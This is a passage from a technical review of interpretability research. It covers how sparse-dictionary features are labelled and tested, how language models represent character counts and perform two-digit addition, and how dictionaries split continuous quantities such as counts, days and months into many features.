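They then used the helix of character counts in Llama's activations to improve the model. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the average activation for each count onto an ideal helix, without training on the model's predictions. This reduced the error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. The improvement is good evidence that the count representation matters for line breaking. But when they copied only the three improved coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so the training must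 also have changed something outside those coordinates.

### Earlier warnings about activating examples

The problem is older than sparse dictionaries. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes a version of it in single neurons of an early language model. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested that it detected song titles, or perhaps a particular sentence structure. In a second dataset, with 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the sentences that most strongly activated it had nothing to do with song titles. The paper recommends testing every hypothesis on several datasets. This helps because two properties that occur together in one corpus may occur separately in another, although the second corpus won't necessarily separate the right ones.

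*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a related objection to naming features after their strongest examples. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet clearly responds to the bridge when it is highly active. But by Anthropic's relevance scores, the median text that activated it had no relevance to the bridge. The post estimates from a graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. In reply, a commenter argued that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones changes the model's predictions less. The post also proposes searching a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking how often the feature is active on it. Activating examples can't show how often the feature misses the phrase, because they leave out every text where it was inactive.

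Automatic scoring of labels can hide the same problem if the comparison texts are poorly chosen. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined a score that compares a label with a unit's strongest examples and a set of random texts. The score failed a check designed to catch overly broad labels. Random texts rarely contain near misses, so if a feature responds only to "can't", they are unlikely to show that the label "negative contractions" is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* addresses this by choosing comparison sentences that closely resemble the activating ones.

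### Checking whether features respond to similar text

Another solution is to have a language model write new test texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for 10 similar ones, without telling it the feature's label. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. These shares are small, but the standard interpretability score did not reveal the problem. If a feature seems to detect harmful requests but responds to only some of them, a researcher who relies on it will miss the others.

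To check whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, the researchers showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature, alongside the feature's activating examples. People rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for real activating examples mixed in as a control. Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature, say for mathematics, does not activate because a more specific one for algebra is active instead.

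The method would probably miss most of the line-breaking features. It cuts each activating example to ten tokens on either side of the active one and keeps a feature only if it is still active on at least 90% of the shortened examples. Ten tokens are about 40 characters, so the cut often removes the previous newline and nearly always removes the full line before it. The filters excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering may favor simpler features.

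### Agents that test labels

A researcher can also test a label by writing texts that should activate the feature if the label is correct. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with language-model agents. The system reads ten activating examples, proposes four explanations and writes a test text for each. It then measures the feature's activity on these texts, uses the results to accept, reject or revise the explanations, and repeats the process.

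One feature in Qwen3-4B had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When the system tested it, the feature activated on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". A feature in Gemma-2-2B activated on locks in computer code, as labeled, but in further tests it did not activate on the lock on a door.

Han's team compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's labeling method on 120 features from three models. They measured how reliably a language model could use each explanation to write text that activated the feature, and how well the explanation predicted the feature's activity on held-out text. Averaged over the models and layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on the first measure and Neuronpedia 0.30, while on the second the gap was smaller, at 0.71 to 0.64. Evidently a poor label can predict activity on existing text nearly as well as a good one and still fail when used to write new text.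 The comparison somewhat favors SAGE, because it revises its explanations using much the same kind of test that produces the first score.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Testing a feature on texts written to fit its label can show that the label is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. If a feature responds to all negative contractions, texts written to fit the label "can't" will still activate it every time. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore also test near misses, texts just outside the label's scope. Their score combines the share of matching texts that activate the feature with the share of near misses that do not. In this example, a near miss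 containing "won't" would activate the feature and lower the label's score.

On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, their agent scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%, with both using just under 800,000 tokens per feature. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0% on a smaller set of 25 features with no budget limit, but used about 13 million tokens per feature. So a specialized agent isn't necessary for good labels, but it produces them with far fewer tokens.

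These scores only concern what activates a feature. Liu and colleagues also increased each feature's activity and recorded which words became more likely. Among the features for which they had reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs, the two differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. In their example, a feature active on words for cats might promote words like "cute". Similarly, a break predictor responds to a long word that won't fit and promotes a newline.

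Designed inputs are especially useful for testing broad labels such as "reasoning", because texts that contain reasoning also tend to contain typical words and phrases. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the reasoning from the wording by inserting tokens into text and having a language model look for counterexamples. Another version of the paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that such features can reflect simple cues that occur alongside reasoning. This is the same difficulty as with features A and B, but reasoning is harder to vary than line width.

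### Choosing what to vary

Whoever designs the test still has to decide which variables to change. Gurnee's team knew to sort tokens by character count because their attribution graph already contained features that seemed to depend on it. An agent can try many more ideas than a person, but it may not try the right one. Liu's agent has a tool that inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. This works well for finding a feature for a particular word, but it can't reveal a dependence on line width because the template contains no wrapped lines.

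Natural text can suggest what to vary. Gurnee's team thought of inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt after looking at what the counting heads did across a wider range of text, including listings of code changes. Half of the 180 comparison strings were also one character repeated, and they were not clearly more disruptive than the others, so the repetition itself was not the cause. Inserting "@@" also affected the model's answers when it was asked directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, whichever option came first.

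Dunefsky and colleagues also moved from natural to constructed text. After finding the heads that count down to the end of a sentence, they searched 10,000 samples of ordinary text for other places where these heads gave a similar output. They found tweets quoted in news articles, table cells of equal width and DNA sequences of equal length. The DNA sequences gave them the idea for their experiment with random strings of equal length.

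Constructed text may also differ from the text a model normally processes. Hardly any real prose has lines of 15 characters, and rewrapped prose lacks headings, indentation and the short lines that end paragraphs. A feature's tuning curve on such text may differ from its behavior in an email or a court ruling. Gurnee's team did not study how the model adapts when the line width changes within a document, or how it handles footnotes and links, whose source code can contain many more characters than the reader sees.

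## Two-digit addition: reading features from every possible input

Rewrapped prose covers only some of the text on which a line-breaking feature might be active. But there are only 10,000 addition problems with two whole numbers below 100, so researchers can run a model on all of them.

Ameisen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" for every *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. They recorded the activity of each transcoder feature on the equals sign, where the model predicts the answer. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied one of the addition features in other kinds of text.

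### Operand plots

An operand plot is a grid with one square for each problem. The axes give the first and second numbers, and the shade of each square shows how active the feature is. Ameisen's team took the idea from Nikankin and colleagues, who had plotted single neurons this way.

The pattern of active squares shows what the feature responds to. Some idealized cases are:

| The feature is active when | Pattern in the grid | Active squares |
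|---|---|---|
| The first number is 36 | One straight line | 100 |
| The sum is 95 | One diagonal line | 96 |
| The sum is between 90 and 94 | A diagonal band | 465 |
| The sum ends in 5 | 20 diagonal lines, ten apart | 1,000 |
| The first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | Separate points, ten apart in both directions | 100 |
| The first number is 34 to 38 and the second 58 to 62 | One small patch | 25 |

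Only *a* and *b* vary in these prompts, so they alone determine a feature's activity on the equals sign. The plot shows that activity for every possible pair, and therefore describes the feature completely on these prompts.

With only a few activating examples, a reader could again give two different features the same label. A feature for a sum of 95 and a feature for any sum ending in 5 could both have "36+59=" and "40+55=" among their examples. In the operand plots, the first feature appears as a single diagonal and the second as 20.

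### How the model adds 36 and 59

In the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=", features on the two numbers represent each number's final digit, exact value and approximate size. Attention heads carry this information to the equals sign, where the model computes the answer's final digit and approximate size along separate paths.

On the final-digit path, a feature for "add a number ending in 9" activates one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the approximate-size path, a feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

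The paths meet in features for sums whose last two digits are 95. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, since it is 3 away and 85 is 7 away. The model can therefore get the right answer from a rough estimate if it is off by less than 5.

At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The paths in the graph have no separate step for the carried 1, because the estimate of the whole sum already accounts for it. But when Lindsey's team asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method. Anyone who chose probe targets from that answer would have looked for a carried digit and had no reason to look for a sum of roughly 92.

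Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" a lookup-table feature. Such a feature is active for a particular combination of inputs and promotes the result, like one entry in a memorized addition table. The feature for "near 36 plus near 60" is also a lookup-table feature, but less precise.

To find out whether other problems work in the same way, the team examined the direct connections between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Such connections are hard to interpret across a whole dictionary, because two features can have a strong connection that has no effect if they are never active together. But most connections between the addition features made sense from the operand plots. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

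### Why a sum takes more than one step

Ameisen and colleagues show that features of the kind they use cannot implement a simpler design, in which each possible sum has its own feature computed directly from the two numbers.

A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If attention has copied the two numbers to the equals sign, the total consists of one part that depends on the first number, one that depends on the second, and a constant:

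*p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c*

Suppose we want a feature that is active whenever the sum is 5. It has to be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. Adding the totals for these two problems gives

*p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c*

The problems 1+3 and 2+4 use the same four parts, so their totals add up to the same number:

*p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)*

If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. The feature is then also active on 1+3 or on 2+4, although those sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It holds for any functions *u* and *v*, so training cannot remove it.

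A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. Let *u* be 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise. Then *u* + *v* exceeds a threshold of 1.5 only if both conditions hold. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can add up the lookup-table features for 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and so on.

The argument depends on the design of the MLP. Llama models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. If these are *a* + *b* − 4.5 and 5.5 − *a* − *b*, their product is positive only when *a* + *b* is 5, so a single neuron could in principle detect that case. A dictionary with ordinary threshold features would still need intermediate steps. Lookup-table features found in such a model might therefore come partly from the dictionary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues attribute lookup-table features to the architecture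 of both the model and the dictionary.

### Changing the features

The team tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity, a stronger change than switching them off.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features on the first number, activity fell along the whole final-digit path, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 with high confidence. They point out that 8 is the final digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading much into such patterns.

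Both wrong answers are in the nineties, which is good evidence that the model computes the approximate size separately from the final digit. Conversely, suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number disrupted the estimate of the sum but not the final-digit path. The graph correctly shows which path affects which part of the answer, but it doesn't predict the exact digit that results when a path fails.

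Replacing a feature is a more precise test than suppressing it, and Lindsey's team did this in a different setting. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was also active on many academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal began around 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the model again has to add 36 and 59. When the team replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the final digit.

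The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement began at minute 6 of the hour, and earlier ones had taken 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

The operand plot and the activating examples each show something about this feature that the other doesn't. The plot covers only prompts that begin with "calc:", so it can't show that the feature is used in citations. Someone who saw only the citations would probably have labeled the feature "years in academic references" unless they noticed the final digits of the volume numbers.

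### Numbers on a helix

At about the same time, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied the same task without a dictionary, beginning with how models represent single numbers.

Researchers ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and saved the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the activations' position along their direction of greatest variation also increased almost linearly with the number.

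Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these findings in one formula. They described the activation for a number *a* as a linear combination of nine terms: *a* itself, and the pair

*cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)*

for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 100 partly because it had a large component and partly because we write numbers in base 10. Each pair places the numbers around a circle, and adding the straight component stretches the circles into a generalized helix.

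Adding two numbers on these circles means adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, a number's position depends only on its final digit, so 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, 36 and 59 are at 36% and 59% of a turn, and their sum is at 95%. Neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle and easy to confuse, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. The short periods therefore make the long period's approximate answer more precise, much as the final digit does in Claude.

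To test the helix formula, the researchers patched its output into GPT-J in place of the real activation for the first number. They ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number and measured how much the patch raised the score of the right answer. At the best layer, the real activation raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. Keeping only the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

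Further tests showed that a few attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B also have a helix for the sum, although it affects the answer less in Llama.

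They could not determine how the MLPs turn two helices into a third. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

*cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b*

which requires multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. An ordinary neuron only adds its inputs before applying its nonlinear function, so it can't compute such a product exactly. This is the same step for which Claude has lookup-table features.

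The dictionary also contained features that the helix does not describe, including important ones that respond to numbers starting with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these features have no simple Fourier form. On other tasks (dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0), the helix also preserved less of what GPT-J uses than the nine directions of greatest variation did.

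But nine terms are a far shorter description than a list of features. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen's team counted 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition, and the features' operand plots do not show that the model's representations of the numbers lie on a few circles. The team accepts that the computation may divide up in a more compact way. Some of the weaker features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may just be side effects of the circular representation. We can't tell from these studies alone how the two accounts fit together, because they examined different models.

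### The same circuit without a dictionary

Researchers found the main features for addition without a dictionary. Before the Claude study, Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons that respond to ranges and final digits, and described the model's method as a "bag of heuristics". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) then looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of features Ameisen's team had listed. The researchers labeled all 10,000 problems with properties such as the final digit of the sum. They measured how well each neuron's contribution to the model's output predicted each label, and found neurons for the same kinds of features. Because the labels came from the dictionary study, this search shows that neurons can represent these properties, but not that someone would have thought of all of them beforehand.

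Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, needed less guidance. They knew that the model must represent the sum at some point, so they trained a search to find a small set of directions that carries it in Llama-3.1-8B. Copying the activation along these directions from one problem to another should make the model give the first problem's answer. The search succeeded right after the MLP in layer 18. The team then found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, whose outputs lie largely along these directions.

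Setting those 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The second drop came mostly from problems with two large numbers, so the team had probably missed some neurons with long periods.

Linear probes for waves of different periods helped explain what the neurons do. Each neuron is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. On each circle, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position. Two neurons handle only whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

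This account partly explains the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not. Because Llama's MLPs are gated, a neuron can read a different number through each of its two weighted sums, then multiply the results. Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 neurons do this when the model answers questions about hours, days and months, which use the same neurons. In plain addition, both weighted sums in every neuron depend on both numbers, so the numbers are less cleanly separated.

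*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined what a dictionary adds to these neurons. It searched three public Llama-3.1-8B transcoders for features whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron. Features that matched Feucht's addition neurons were the only ones with strong effects on the answer. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the neurons themselves, so the transcoders had largely relearned units the model already had.

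So the core of two-digit addition can be found without a dictionary. But addition is unusually easy to study this way, because the prompt states both numbers, the answer appears at a known token, and anyone can list the sum and its digits as possible targets. Line breaking was harder because researchers had to think of line width as a separate quantity and look for it on the newline.

Neurons may be good units for more than addition. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight transcoder features with clear peaks at particular character counts, and seven of them closely followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. They found an exception when the same model translated the Russian word for "red". The three active neurons each had several unrelated meanings, while the transcoder features each combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red.

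## Continuous quantities that a dictionary splits into many features

The number of characters on a line is a single quantity, but Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each covering a range of counts. A feature has one fixed direction and can only vary in strength. The model's activation changes direction as the count grows, so no single feature can represent the whole range of counts.

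### Ten features along one curve

The average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve. The team identified its six dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

Two or three of the ten features are active at most counts. As the count grows, one feature fades and the next gets stronger, so a count between two features' peaks is represented by a mixture of their directions. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed the true curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular spot.

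A circle shows why a dictionary uses more features than a curve has dimensions. Suppose a quantity runs around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has four features, pointing right, up, left and down. Two neighboring features can reproduce any point between them exactly. A point halfway between them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. The sparsity penalty depends on this total. With eight evenly spaced features, the highest total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Extra features therefore lower the loss even though the reconstruction was already perfect, but the reductions soon become tiny.

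In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), researchers trained dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle. Covering the circle with more features lowered the loss slightly. They warn that a dictionary may therefore use extra features on a common curve and miss rarer properties.

### Why the curve ripples

Comparing count and width requires only two dimensions. The other dimensions help the model tell neighboring counts apart, because 150 counts would be crowded together on a circle, and a curve that winds through more dimensions leaves more room between them.

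A simple curve of this kind in five dimensions has these coordinates at angle θ:

*(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5*

While θ goes around once, the last two coordinates go around twice. Every point is still at distance 1 from the origin, but the curve is 41% longer than a circle of radius 1. The cosine similarity between two points depends on how far apart they are in θ:

| Difference in θ | Similarity on a plain circle | Similarity on the five-dimensional curve |
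|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.20 |

On the longer curve, similarity falls faster at first, so nearby points are easier to distinguish. It then dips below zero and rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in the average activations, the probe directions and the feature directions. With 150 dimensions, the model could make each count's vector similar to its neighbors and perpendicular to all the others. In a few dimensions it can only approximate that pattern, and the approximation error appears as faint similarities between distant counts.

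The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbors on each side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. Ripples can therefore arise from packing many ordered values into few dimensions, without anything specific to language.

A single matrix can also slide the whole five-dimensional curve along itself, because adding a fixed angle to θ rotates each pair of coordinates. The boundary heads use this to align each count with a slightly larger width. Most tightly packed curves can't be shifted this way. Claude's curve is close to one built from sine and cosine waves, which explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of PCA directions.

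### Whether the model uses the curve

Claude's line breaks got worse when the researchers deleted the dimensions containing the curve in average activations, which suggests that the model uses the curve and that it isn't just a by-product. This test can mislead if the same dimensions also encode other properties, because deleting them removes those properties too. The researchers considered this less likely here because nearly every token has a character count, which leaves less room for other properties in those dimensions.

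Replacing the count within those six dimensions also changed whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the deletion because it shows that the model uses particular values there. The replacement tests the six-dimensional space and the points in it, but doesn't show that the path between the points matters.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari (2026) tracked such a curve as it formed. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one line width. The counting curve emerged fairly abruptly, just as the line breaks became accurate. Deleting the count's directions had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape. This shows when the curve became useful, but because the text had only one line width, it doesn't show whether the curve represents the count or the characters remaining.

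### The complexity tax

The ten features describe the count accurately, but they make the next step look complicated. If line width also had ten features, fully describing a boundary head would mean listing 100 pairs of features, each with its own contribution to the attention score. The curves give a simpler description, in which the head rotates one curve onto the other with an offset.

Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a complexity tax. A researcher who stops at the features may have an account of the computation that is true but more complicated than necessary. Gurnee and colleagues still consider any true and understandable account a considerable success.

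The simpler account requires knowing in advance which quantity to use. The team drew the curve by sorting tokens by character count, a quantity they had identified from the overlapping features. They describe their success as "an existence proof more than a general recipe", since many concepts have no obvious number to sort by. They relied on features alone for the steps that predict the next word.

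### Circles for days and months

Before the line-breaking study, Engels, Michaud and colleagues had used dictionary features to find curved representations (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They reasoned that a dictionary would cover a circle with many features whose directions resemble their neighbors', so they grouped features by the cosine similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed the activations from each group's features alone and plotted the result. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, all in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

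The researchers searched automatically by scoring how hard each group was to split into simpler parts. A group that represents latitude and longitude might split into two independent quantities, and one for breeds of dog might split into parts that never occur together, but a circle does not split in either way. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. However, the researchers had already spotted these three by eye, and they could not explain why they found few other interpretable groups.

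They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

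The team also compared a circle found by a probe trained on labels with one in a plane found by the dictionary. At layer 8 of Mistral, where they had fitted both, moving the day along the probe's circle shifted the scores toward the new answer by 2.58 on average, against 2.01 for the dictionary's. When they reused the circles at layer 6, the probe's had almost no effect, while the dictionary's still shifted the scores by 2.32. The dictionary's directions apparently represent the day across several layers, but the team still needed labels to place the days within the dictionary's plane.

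### Adding months without turning the circle

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. If a model stores the months on a circle, we might have expected it to turn halfway around the circle instead.

To show this, the researchers copied part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, from a question about six months after August, the model answered an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. The model also represented sums of 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both lead to September. The sum appears at layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

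This also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On questions it answered wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying the activation into an addition problem produced the right sum in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

The result is consistent with the earlier experiments on the circle. Moving a month along the circle changes the number that goes into the addition, so it changes the answer even if the model never adds by rotating the circle. Knowing the shape of a stored quantity therefore isn't enough to determine how the model calculates with it.

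The researchers also changed the model's answers about months using probes trained only on ordinary addition, which is good evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire, the company behind the work, calls its story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

Todd and colleagues tested the same account by training Llama to place months and offsets on cleaner circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy on offsets of up to 95 months rose from 36% to 73%, about as much as it did with ordinary training on the answers. As with line breaking, copying only the improved circles into the original model hardly helped, so the training had also changed something else.

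### A continuous ring or seven separate days

Drawing a circle through the points for the seven days of the week suggests that the positions between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. At an early layer, they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day's position and changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

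The time of day did shift an activation along the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane that does encode the time of day changed the prediction by one to two hours.

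In sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly moved toward the center of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days, so these sentences didn't fill the gaps between days either.

A dictionary with one feature per day may be closer to how the model represents weekdays than a smooth curve is. Gupta and colleagues point out that the model is especially likely to represent weekdays as separate states because there are only seven of them. Character counts are also whole numbers, but Claude's estimate is typically off by about five characters, so it seems unlikely that Claude represents them with 150 separate states.

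### Finding curves from features that are active together

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how dictionaries divide up curves more generally. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied quantities such as temperature, color and the year.

A dictionary could represent a curve that lies in three dimensions with three features that are always active together and act as coordinates. It could also use a separate feature for each stretch of the curve. The researchers found something between these extremes, which they call dilution. Several partly redundant features were active at each point, and reconstructing the curve well took many more features than the curve had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active at ten-year intervals,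 while others carried information about the decade.

Reading such features one at a time hides the quantity they share. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one feature is labeled as being about cold weather and another as being about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither indicates that the features cover opposite ends of one scale.

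Grouping features by direction, as the search for calendar circles did, can miss such a pair, because features for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at when features are active. They described the pattern on each token with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

*p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)*

Here *sᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. *hᵢ* accounts for how often the feature is active overall, and *Jᵢⱼ* measures how strongly features *i* and *j* are associated once the model has accounted for all the others. A positive *J* means they tend to be active together, and a negative *J* means they tend to exclude each other. Either is a clue that the features lie on the same curve. For example, features for hot and cold weather are rarely active together, so a search for features that are often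 active together would miss their connection.

This measure was among the best two of five at separating features for days, colors and temperature, while cosine similarity failed. The comparison used only three features for each quantity, and the researchers had chosen them using labels. When they ran the method without labels on a whole dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still consider the method a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the pattern, and they would prefer dictionaries that learn curves directly.

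### How the split depends on the dictionary

Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening at higher counts. The ten counting features are therefore probably not an accident of one dictionary, which a larger dictionary might replace by cutting the curve into 20 or 100 pieces. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the features. A circle has no starting point, so rotating all of its features by the same angle would not change the loss.

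The consistency suggests that the ranges reflect something about the model or its text, but not that Claude has ten separate parts for counting. Five attention heads first produce the curve. Each writes along a nearly straight line, and the sum of their outputs is curved. In Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, most of the known counting features follow single neurons, so much of the division into ranges exists in the model before anyone trains a dictionary.

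Dictionary size matters more in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others worsened it because they duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

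Larger dictionaries also combined properties that smaller ones represented separately. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the nine-feature dictionary, even though its features hide that color and shape are separate properties.

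To look for such combinations, the team trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the features were not simply sums of these parts.

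These findings conflict with the counting features less than they seem to. Claude's dictionaries had features for the same ranges of counts, but they also had features for a range of counts in lines of a certain width. These combine two quantities, much as a "blue square" feature combines color and shape. A larger dictionary may therefore add counting features without dividing the count more finely. Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that suits every purpose and recommend trying several for each task.

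## Othello-GPT: a probe with the wrong labels and a dictionary that missed the board

It is hard to tell what a dictionary has missed, because nobody has a complete list of the properties that a language model represents. This is easier to check in a model trained on the moves of a board game. The moves determine what is on each square, so researchers can test whether a probe or a dictionary recovers it from the model's activations.

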